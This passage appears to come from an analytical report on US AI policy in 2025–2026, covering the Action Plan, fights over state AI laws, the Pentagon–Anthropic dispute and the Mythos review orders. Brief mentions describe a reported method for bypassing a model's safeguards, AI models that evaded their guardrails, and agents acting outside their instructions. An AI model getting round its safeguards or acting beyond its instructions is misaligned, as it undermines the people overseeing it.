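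The administration also influenced what companies and advocacy groups wrote. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) noted that many companies aligned their comments with the administration's optimistic, pro-industry position. OpenAI opened its comment with Trump's January order and a line from Vance's Paris speech. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, used two of the order's stated aims, "National security" and "Human flourishing", as headings. Since even a safety group used the administration's language, the same language in an investor's comment is weak evidence of who persuaded whom.

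### The comment closest to e/acc

Alliance for the Future, a less famous group, submitted the most openly accelerationist comment. Its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) asks for "permissionless" AI development, meaning that nobody should need a licence or a bureaucrat's approval. Its main historical example is Japan, which largely shut out the West in the seventeenth century and could not resist the American warships that arrived in 1853. The example supports keeping up with rivals, but it does not show that every safety rule makes a country fall behind.

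One request in this comment closely resembles the plan's clause on state laws. The group wanted Congress to override those laws and, if that proved impossible, suggested using "conditional federal grants" to encourage states to regulate lightly. Four months later, the White House told agencies to consider limiting AI-related funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective.

Despite the striking resemblance, the drafters did not need to get this method from Alliance for the Future. A closer model was Senate Republicans' attempt in June 2025 to tie broadband money to a moratorium on state AI laws. Washington has also long used this method. In 1984, Congress pressed states to raise their drinking age to 21 by threatening to withhold highway money.

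The plan contradicts Alliance for the Future on AI safety. The group dismissed much safety research as "rigged experiments" and said that claims of an uncontrollable AI lacked evidence. The plan says that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood, and recommends a federal programme to study interpretability and control. The group also wanted America to stay out of AI treaties, whereas the plan calls for it to stay in international bodies and argue for lighter rules there.

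### Larger studies of the comments

*AI in every home*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), compares the plan with far more comments. It sets aside more than 9,000 comments from individuals and examines about 755 from companies, non-profits, local governments, professional associations and academics. It sorts the plan's recommendations into those that match common themes in the comments and those that seem to come from the administration.

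| Common in the comments and in the plan | Mostly the administration's own | Common in the comments but missing from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and training | Action against "woke AI" | Guidance on copyright |
| Data centres and energy | Funding pressure on states with strict AI rules | A federal privacy law |
| Cooperation between government and industry | Reviews of past Federal Trade Commission cases | Guardrails for high-risk uses |

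Accelerationists would have liked the Federal Trade Commission item. The drafters asked for a review of investigations begun under Biden, so that the commission would not pursue theories of liability that burden AI companies. They also suggested revisiting companies' existing settlements. This item and the pressure on states are two of the administration's own additions, and both are closer to the investors' wishes than to the average comment.

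IAPP's analysis does not report how many organisations made each request, and what counts as a "common theme" is a matter of judgement. A proposal can also match hundreds of comments without having been influenced by any of them. For example, officials would have known that data centres use electricity without reading comments from 755 organisations.

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard working paper on the same comments, found broad support for light regulation among companies but described their views as far from uniform. Civil society groups put more weight on reducing risks and holding companies accountable. The paper shows that light regulation was already popular with businesses well outside the e/acc movement, but it cannot show whose requests succeeded because it came out before the plan.

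Ordinary people seem to have had much less effect. According to IAPP, nearly all individual commenters were worried about AI companies training on copyrighted work. The plan doesn't address copyright, so neither they nor the companies got what they wanted. At the launch, however, Trump sided with the companies, saying that copyright enforcement should not hold back innovation.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of federal AI proceedings, kept 2,664 of 13,698 comments, about a fifth. The researchers dropped attachments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also dropped mass campaigns, because earlier research had found that these have little measurable influence on final rules. Long comments take time and expertise to write, which favours organisations that can pay for both.

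### Parts of the plan that do not fit e/acc

An e/acc supporter could accept the first part of the plan, on removing regulation, almost unchanged. Much of the rest gives the government more to do, which fits poorly with the e/acc founders' distrust of central planning. The plan's more than 90 policy actions include new research programmes, testing centres and export controls.

The drafters asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The center was previously called the AI Safety Institute, until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. Although the new name dropped the word "safety", much of the work that Anthropic wanted to preserve remained. People outside the safety movement had also wanted to keep the institute. TechTarget reported that Hodan Omaar, an analyst at a think tank that favours innovation,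 recommended preserving it but refocusing it on standards.

The plan recommends a research programme on AI interpretability and control, led by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Its rationale is that commanders will not trust AI in life-or-death situations if they cannot predict what it will do. An accelerationist can agree, because people adopt reliable technology faster.

**Biosecurity.** Under the plan, institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that check both the customer and the genetic sequence, and this requirement would be enforced rather than left to the institutions' word. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) and Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked the administration to keep the existing screening framework. But Trump had already ordered its revision in a May 2025 order on dangerous biological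 research, so the idea may have reached the plan through officials who were worried about laboratory leaks rather than AI.

America's AI Action Plan recommended that the government explore using location checks on advanced chips to stop smuggling, and that it persuade allies to adopt American export controls. These proposals suit a China hawk much better than a believer in free markets. The administration's actions were less hawkish than its plan. In May 2025 it had scrapped Biden's rule on chip exports, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation had all wanted to keep in some form. Nine days before the plan came out, Nvidia said that the government would let it sell the H20 to China again.

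**"Woke AI".** On the day the plan was launched, Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying language models with what he considered left-wing bias. The plan would also remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks. A consistent opponent of regulation would object to officials judging a chatbot's politics. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in a published comment that efforts to combat ideological bias could stifle experimentation.

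The order on "woke AI" has one of the clearest documented links to the investors' circle. Sacks publicly credited Chris Rufo, a conservative activist from Andreessen's group chats, with helping to define "woke" for it. The order placed a new condition on AI companies, so the circle was evidently passing on conservative politics as well as accelerationism.

### The fight over state AI laws

Accelerationists and large technology companies agreed most closely about state laws, which Google, OpenAI and a16z all asked the administration to override. The idea of a moratorium also came from outside the investors' circle. In May 2024, Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, proposed that Congress pause new AI regulation for a "learning period", which he compared to a 1998 law that temporarily stopped states from taxing internet access.

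In 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium on state and local AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill. For ten years, it would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most laws that specifically regulate AI. The House passed the bill by one vote on 22 May, and at least one Republican, Marjorie Taylor Greene, later said she had not known the moratorium was in it.

The Senate could pass the bill with a simple majority only if its provisions dealt mainly with the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the commerce committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition for receiving certain broadband money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the idea. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about children and her state's law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices.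 She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions, but she withdrew her support a day later.

The Senate then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. The moratorium had more support than the vote suggests, because its supporters, including Cruz, gave up and voted to remove it once they knew they would lose. Still, Republican leaders, with 53 seats, could not find enough votes for a policy that the White House, a16z and several of the world's richest companies wanted.

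The action plan, published three weeks later, took a weaker approach. IAPP describes it as going as far as possible without new legislation. The plan also says that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. This was probably a concession to the Republicans who had just defeated a complete ban on state AI laws, since nobody who wanted such a ban would have added that sentence.

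Supporters kept pushing for federal preemption of state AI laws. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* praised the plan but warned that a later administration could easily undo it, and asked Congress to override state laws. Alliance for the Future told the White House that the lack of a national framework was the biggest barrier to AI. Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill in late 2025 and failed again.

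Trump then acted alone. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order with four main parts:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states over AI laws, for example on the ground that they unlawfully regulate trade between states.
- The Commerce Department would list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and states on the list could lose some broadband money.
- Two federal regulators would consider national standards or policies that might displace state rules.
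- Sacks and Michael Kratsios would write a proposal for Congress.

The executive order was much closer to what accelerationists wanted than the action plan had been, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law; only Congress or the courts can. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the AI safety law that Alex Bores had co-written, later the same month.

The White House published the resulting framework on 20 March 2026. It recommends that Congress stop states from regulating AI development and from punishing developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. It also recommends against creating a federal agency to regulate AI. These proposals follow the accelerationists' demands on state laws, liability and licensing more closely than any earlier document from the administration had.

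The framework's reasoning also resembles a16z's. The firm argued in March 2025 that the federal government must lead because the market for AI development is "inherently a national one" that affects commerce, national security and foreign relations. A year later, the White House gave nearly the same reasons, saying that AI development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. Krishnan, formerly of a16z, worked on the framework. But these are standard legal grounds for federal power, and any competent lawyer arguing for it would have used them.

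The framework also reflects what supporters had learned from their defeat. It would leave states free to enforce general laws that protect children, and it asks Congress to protect creators from AI imitations and households from higher electricity bills caused by data centres. Blackburn had raised two of those issues in 2025. The investors also softened their language. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* rejects the idea of having to choose between innovation and safety, and asks Congress to protect individuals and families as well as start-ups.

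When Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, it had still not overridden state AI laws. Some Democrats support preemption, but the party will probably want national safety rules in exchange for giving up state ones. The result might be closer to the bargain OpenAI offered in 2025, perhaps with compulsory testing, than to the moratorium.

### Would another Republican administration have done the same?

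The best comparison is the first Trump administration's 2020 guidance to agencies on AI, which predates e/acc. It warned against a precautionary approach that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard, and it mentioned acting against burdensome state laws that stood in the way of a national market. These were two of the accelerationists' main arguments.

Much of what followed in 2025 would have appealed to almost any Republican president, who would probably have repealed Biden's order, sped up permits, encouraged the armed forces to use AI and opposed European rules. Business groups could also favour deregulation without accepting effective accelerationism's thermodynamic theory of history. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which represents businesses of all kinds, endorsed the aims of the January order. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, appears in a White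 House collection of praise for the action plan, reproduced by the American Presidency Project.

A Democratic president might also have adopted some of the plan. In January 2025, Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres. His Commerce Department had studied open-weight models in 2024 and recommended against restricting them for the time being. The Trump plan favours open models much more strongly, and many people who worry about China would have preferred to keep the best ones secret. But after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model in January 2025, China hawks could also argue that America needed open models of its own.

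The repeated attempts to stop state AI laws are harder to explain without the investors. Republicans usually say that they want to leave decisions to the states, and most of the party's senators had just voted against a moratorium, which lost 99 to 1. AI was also unpopular with voters. An ordinary administration might well have moved on, but Sacks kept raising the idea until Trump agreed to the December order. Large companies wanted the same thing and had lobbyists to ask for it, but the investors had a colleague in the White House who could ask the president several times.

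Sacks and the industry also seem more likely than an ordinary China hawk to have been behind the sales of AI chips abroad. Sacks argued that if America refused to sell chips, other countries would buy them from China, and Alliance for the Future had made a similar argument. Nvidia had an even stronger reason to make this argument, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, could meet with Trump directly.

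Nobody involved appears to have published an account of who wrote each part of the action plan. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, signed the introduction to the plan, *Winning the Race* (White House, 2025). Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball as the primary staff drafter. Ball's concern about AI risks may explain why the plan gives more weight to interpretability and testing than Andreessen's manifesto does. Many agencies would also have reviewed the text, and some of the most routine provisions may be things that officials had wanted for years.

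Observers of the launch mostly credited the accelerationists. The *All-In* podcast co-hosted the event, and Trump signed three orders on stage. Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, called it a "victory lap" for the accelerationists. Goldman traces their view of AI to Andreessen's 2023 writing and argues that this view had almost completely displaced the people who worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden. This describes well who had access to the White House, but it overlooks how many of the safety side's requests were in the plan.

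Metcalf (2025), in *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism*, goes much further, arguing that technology investors and the far right share a strategy of using AI to restructure society without democratic consent. The essay, published a month before the plan, names Verdon and Andreessen and cites the rapid use of AI in federal agencies as evidence. The concern about consent has some basis, since voters did not ask for a moratorium on state AI laws. But Metcalf combines Nick Land's pessimism, Andreessen's optimism and Elon Musk's cuts to government into one movement, and offers no evidence that these people agreed on a strategy. The investors' main legislative project also went to Congress, where elected senators defeated it.

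Academic research has not settled how far these ideas influenced government policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare Andreessen's manifesto with texts from two rival camps and argue that such stories can narrow the options governments consider. They do not test whether this happened in the United States. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, studied 14 texts by leading figures in AI and found a wide range of views, with more faith in technology after ChatGPT's release. By design, the study makes no claims about the texts' effects on society.

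Alternatively, the accelerationists may have supplied language and people for a policy Republicans already wanted. This reading fits the January order well and most of the action plan fairly well, because the policies came first and e/acc added little to them. It fits the December 2025 order and the March 2026 framework less well, because the investors' circle kept pressing a demand that Congress had rejected and that divided the president's own party. Sacks and Krishnan then helped write that demand into official policy. Even so, none of the documents mentions e/acc's idea of the will of the universe, and the arguments the investors' circle used, about start-ups, China and conflicting state laws, could have come from any business lobby.

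## Where security fears and opposition on the right overrode acceleration

By early 2026, people from the investors' circle had helped write most of their demands into official policy. That alone does not show they had captured the government, which would mean that contrary evidence no longer affected its choices. The events of 2026 were a fair test, because a captured administration would have carried on as before when the military quarrelled with an AI company, a new model alarmed security officials, and part of Trump's own coalition asked him to regulate.

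### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US military under contracts that prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. It refused on 26 February, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

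Hegseth announced the next day that he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Department of War*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces his post, in which he mocked the company's links to effective altruism and accused it of wanting "veto power" over military operations. He also said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. His formal decision on 3 March was narrower and covered Claude's use in the department's own systems. Officials had 180 days to remove the model.

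The two sides were closer on autonomous weapons than Hegseth suggested in his post. A commenter in the same discussion noted that Anthropic thought the technology was not yet reliable enough but did not object to such weapons on principle.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave most of the official reasons. He pointed out that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

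The courts reached different results because the government used two different laws. A federal court in California set aside one designation on 27 August. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law did not require a bad motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law to address sabotage and deception. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same designation.

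Although accelerationists disliked Anthropic, the judges found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. They rejected the argument that the label was retaliation for Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety, which they agreed was protected speech. Hegseth's insults show hostility, but he would probably have fought any supplier that claimed a say over military operations.

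The outcome was awkward for accelerationists. It suited them that Hegseth wanted the armed forces to adopt AI faster and with fewer limits, but he pursued this by punishing a private company for its terms of sale.

### Mythos and the cancelled signing

Anthropic's Mythos model was far better than earlier models at finding flaws in software, a skill that criminals could use to break into banks or hospitals. Anthropic therefore shared it only with the government and a small group of technology companies and financial institutions. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the White House then stopped Anthropic from adding more companies. The White House did not treat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way, although tests by OpenAI and a British government institute found that model almost as capable.

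Officials disagreed about what to do next. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response, while the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies competed for control of model testing. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration uses for medicines. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

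They eventually settled on a voluntary plan under which AI companies could give national security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support, and the White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May.

Trump called off the signing that morning, while some of the executives were still travelling to Washington. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him since the previous evening. Sacks no longer had an official role as AI czar, but he had attended briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. His direct appeal to Trump surprised some White House staff, according to *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*.

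Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary vetting would become a licensing system in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Both worries were reasonable. A company that refused to take part might struggle to win federal contracts, for instance, and governments often keep new powers after the officials who promised to use them sparingly have left.

An unnamed source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Accelerationists had spread "doomer" as an insult on Twitter, and now it was part of a reason for not signing a presidential order. But the same source said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, Sacks was persuading someone who already half agreed with him, although Trump had been ready to sign until the calls began.

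Musk and Zuckerberg were also developing models that the agencies might have reviewed. That explains their calls at least as well as accelerationism does, especially for Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

### What Sacks won in the June order

Trump signed a revised order in private on 2 June, twelve days after cancelling the ceremony. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works as follows:

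1. Several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that the people who defend important computer systems get the model early.

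The order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the rejected May draft did too, so the clause was not a new concession to Sacks. It also does not fully resolve his worry, since another president could replace the order.

The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compared the two versions and found only two notable differences. The review period fell from 90 days to 30, though some people in the industry had wanted 14. The agencies must also now consult the commerce secretary, along with the officials already listed. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly JD Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

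Cooksey is right about the text, though the shorter period mattered to companies. Basu reports that Sacks and industry leaders considered three months an eternity in AI development. A company that wanted good relations with the government could accept a 30-day delay much more easily than a 90-day one.

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing AI models before release. This overstates the change a little, because companies were already voluntarily submitting models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The larger change was giving a central role to the NSA, which has the classified information and hacking expertise that the center often lacks.

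A few days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. He told agencies to adopt AI faster and to make sure that no company could, without permission, disable or alter a system the military relied on, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The Pentagon had already signed agreements with eight other AI companies in May. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) notes that the memorandum also bans unlawful surveillance of Americans. The ban was close to one of Anthropic's two conditions, but it left the government to decide which surveillance was lawful.

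### The export-control directive of 12 June

On 12 June, ten days after ruling out compulsory licensing under the order, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress created to limit access to sensitive goods and technology abroad, to direct Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the models. The ban also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not check every customer's nationality.

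Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) is the main source for the government's reasons. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic said it had examined the method and found that it exposed only a few simple software flaws, which other companies' models could find without any bypass. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

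Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. But if officials had a strong case, they could have told the company what to fix. Both models returned on 1 July, after less than three weeks.

Anthropic, which accelerationists accuse of wanting regulation, was now objecting to a government ban. It said it still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The administration had promised to free the industry, but it had gone further in restricting it than Biden, whose 2023 order only made developers report their safety tests.

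In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. OpenAI was next to face restrictions, limiting the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. The analysis argues that the United States now licenses AI models in practice. Sacks had feared this outcome in May, though it came about through an old export law and informal pressure.

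### From "hoax" to outside auditors

Trump sounded like an accelerationist again in September, just after a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had attracted wide attention in Washington with warnings about AI. On 14 September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, paused a live interview at the *All-In* Summit to take a call from Trump. According to Basu, Trump got a raucous reception as he called fears of AI catastrophe a "hoax".

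Fifteen days later Trump signed a safety accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* adds that it left room for later federal legislation. Anthropic signed four days after losing its appeal against the Pentagon, so the government was treating the company as both a security risk and a partner in AI safety.

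The accord did not require anyone to slow down. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The charter the group adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid progress in AI.

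The task force immediately passed part of this work back to the investors' circle. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs. The study will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of AI models. Council members such as Andreessen, Zuckerberg and Huang know the industry well, but they will help judge the dangers of products they sell or invest in.

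Trump's own statements remained hard to reconcile. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, November 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). A voluntary accord fits both remarks, but a law forcing companies to accept outside audits would seem to conflict with the later one.

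The six companies accepted their first deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether the company is complying.

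According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should stop models from getting into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". That directly addresses the danger of AI agents acting outside their instructions, which Trump's "hoax" remark had seemed to dismiss.

But the commitments are weak. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no clear penalty for missing a deadline and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" they must monitor. They have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

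California's SB 1047, which Andreessen's firm had fought in 2024, would have required outside audits from 2026. The White House was now asking the largest companies to accept such audits voluntarily, whereas Guillaume Verdon had predicted in 2023 that independent AI auditors would emerge because customers would want them.

### Opposition in Trump's own coalition

Many of Trump's supporters had never liked the alliance with Silicon Valley. In the week of the cancelled signing, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, published a letter asking him to test and approve powerful AI models before companies released them. Humans First, a conservative group that says technology should serve people and not replace them, organised the letter. The founders of e/acc welcome nonhuman minds, which puts them sharply at odds with the populists on this point.

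Some religious conservatives have similar objections. Kahn describes many Christians as deeply suspicious of AI, which they see as a "false god". In May 2025 two evangelical leaders who had advised Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to him in more moderate terms. They supported AI that could cure diseases but opposed building machines that were smarter than people and that nobody knew how to control.

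Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has proposed much stricter rules than the White House has. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill requiring developers to submit advanced AI systems to an Energy Department testing programme before release. Companies that did not comply could face fines of at least $1 million a day. He and Dick Durbin, also a Democrat, proposed a second bill letting people harmed by AI products sue the developers. The two bills conflict with the accelerationists' demands on licensing and liability.

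Republican state officials, by contrast, mostly complained that Washington wanted to take away their power to pass laws. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who wanted his state to regulate AI, objected in December 2025 that a president could not override state legislatures by executive order.

These groups had the most success on state laws, where Republican governors and senators helped defeat the moratorium. Public opinion was also on their side. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The groups had much less success with the rules for frontier models, where Bannon and the other signatories asked for mandatory approval but got only voluntary testing from Trump.

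Security officials seem to have had more influence than the populists over policy on frontier models. The June order concentrates on cyberattacks, barely addresses jobs, children or religion, and gives the main decision to the NSA. Opposition on the right probably made it easier for Trump to sign an order that the technology investors disliked, but he was already considering the issue because of Mythos.

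### How Trump's technology backers reacted

Sacks lobbied privately against the review plan and stayed close to the president after losing part of the argument. Andreessen does not appear to have publicly broken with Trump over the order or the export controls, and he kept his seat on the science council. He had said that barriers to AI cause avoidable deaths, so this was a mild response to a government that had just taken two models off the market.

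In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), technology writer Mike Masnick says he thinks Andreessen and Ben Horowitz backed Trump mainly because they wanted access and power. When they endorsed Trump on a podcast in 2024, they complained at length that Biden and his top financial regulator would not meet them. They also described a three-hour dinner with Trump and their friendship with members of his family.

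Masnick's explanation fits the backers' continued loyalty, but the podcast also supports a more charitable one. Horowitz said on it that governments should regulate AI "when things start happening that do need regulation", rather than try to anticipate problems. A model that can find serious flaws in widely used software might meet that standard. He also recalled Trump telling them that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win, so the backers knew before the election that Trump was not a pure accelerationist.

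Other technology leaders objected more to the method than to the aim. In July, Fortune quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, describing Washington's AI policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

### Four explanations for the change

Klare thinks the administration became more cautious because of new evidence, including AI models that evaded their guardrails and Mythos's skill at hacking. The timing supports him on Mythos, since officials began to plan reviews soon after seeing what it could do. That response suggests the investors' circle had not captured the government. His evidence that misbehaving models had an effect is weaker, because he quotes an AI safety campaigner rather than an official. The change was also smaller than it looked, because the 2025 AI Action Plan had already recommended testing frontier models for cyber risks. Trump could therefore act on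 Mythos without giving up his general opposition to regulation.

One explanation is that the investors' network diluted each measure. Its main successes were the shorter review period and a voluntary accord without penalties, and Sacks's council will write the study of AI risks. This explanation fits well for policies that took weeks to negotiate, because investors had time to call the president, but it fits poorly for the export-control directive, which took effect within hours. It also overstates Sacks's role in the ban on licensing, which officials had put in the draft before he objected.

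**Trump followed his own interests.** He wanted to beat China, avoid blame for a disaster and keep the support of both populists and technology executives. This would explain why he called AI fears a hoax in front of investors and signed a safety accord two weeks later. But almost any decision can be made to fit this explanation, since a strict licensing law would have counted as pleasing the populists and doing nothing as pleasing the investors. It better explains how a few phone calls could cancel a signing that several departments had spent weeks preparing.

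**Officials improvised because they had no rules ready.** Every industry-wide measure was voluntary, while the two formal bans applied only to Anthropic and relied on export and military purchasing laws. Officials used whatever powers they already had, as one would expect of a government that had repealed its predecessor's AI order, failed to agree on a new law and then faced a model that frightened officials. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework (The Information, November 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

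Improvisation explains the form of the measures better than the other three accounts, and it is compatible with evidence having prompted them. It is also bad for accelerationists, because investors can plan around a 30-day review but not around a letter that arrives on a Friday afternoon and shuts down a product. An accelerationist could reply that a bad directive may disappear in three weeks, as this one did, whereas a bad law can last for decades. That is a fair argument against a badly written law, but Congress could also pass a law that limits officials by requiring them to show their evidence and decide by a fixed date, and Anthropic had neither protection in June.

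## Organised messaging by both camps

While officials argued about how to test frontier models, people on both sides of the AI debate paid for fellowships, advertisements, videos and publicity. Each side describes the other's efforts as a covert campaign. Some of these accusations include names and sums of money, but others are based on little more than a shared vocabulary.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

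In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, argued on X that public distrust of AI was not organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups that effective altruist billionaires had supposedly funded to spread fear. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the charge to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI catastrophe. Weiss-Blatt says a few donors have given more than $1 billion to study or reduce the risk. Dustin Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is by far the largest, and the others include Sam Bankman-Fried, Jaan Tallinn of Skype and Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc.

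The funding in Weiss-Blatt's total is real, but much of it did not pay for messaging. The total includes research, and Open Philanthropy has funded technical work on alignment. A grant to study how people can control an AI model is not propaganda, even if a campaigner later quotes the results.

Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed public opinion. It found that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Stanford University's AI Index published the same figures in 2025, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. A campaign aimed at American voters is unlikely to explain why the Dutch figure is even lower than the American one.

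Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it thinks technology has greatly improved human life and that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, answered Sacks more directly. He said that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the billionaires' main concerns, and that a risk is no less serious because rich people believe in it. His second point still holds, but the first is less true now, since 63% of Americans in a Politico poll from September 2026 thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

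Weiss-Blatt also argues that the network is "top down" rather than a grassroots movement. This is a better criticism than Sacks's, because an organisation that depends on one foundation has good reason to share that foundation's priorities, even if nobody gives it orders. Writers in Marc Andreessen's group chats felt similar pressure to please the billionaires there.

### Staff, research and journalism

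In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI policy. Horizon is a non-profit that started in 2022 with Open Philanthropy's support. Some fellows worked at the Pentagon, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and others worked for congressional committees. Critics feared that the fellows would steer officials towards hypothetical catastrophes and away from present harms, and that this would help OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

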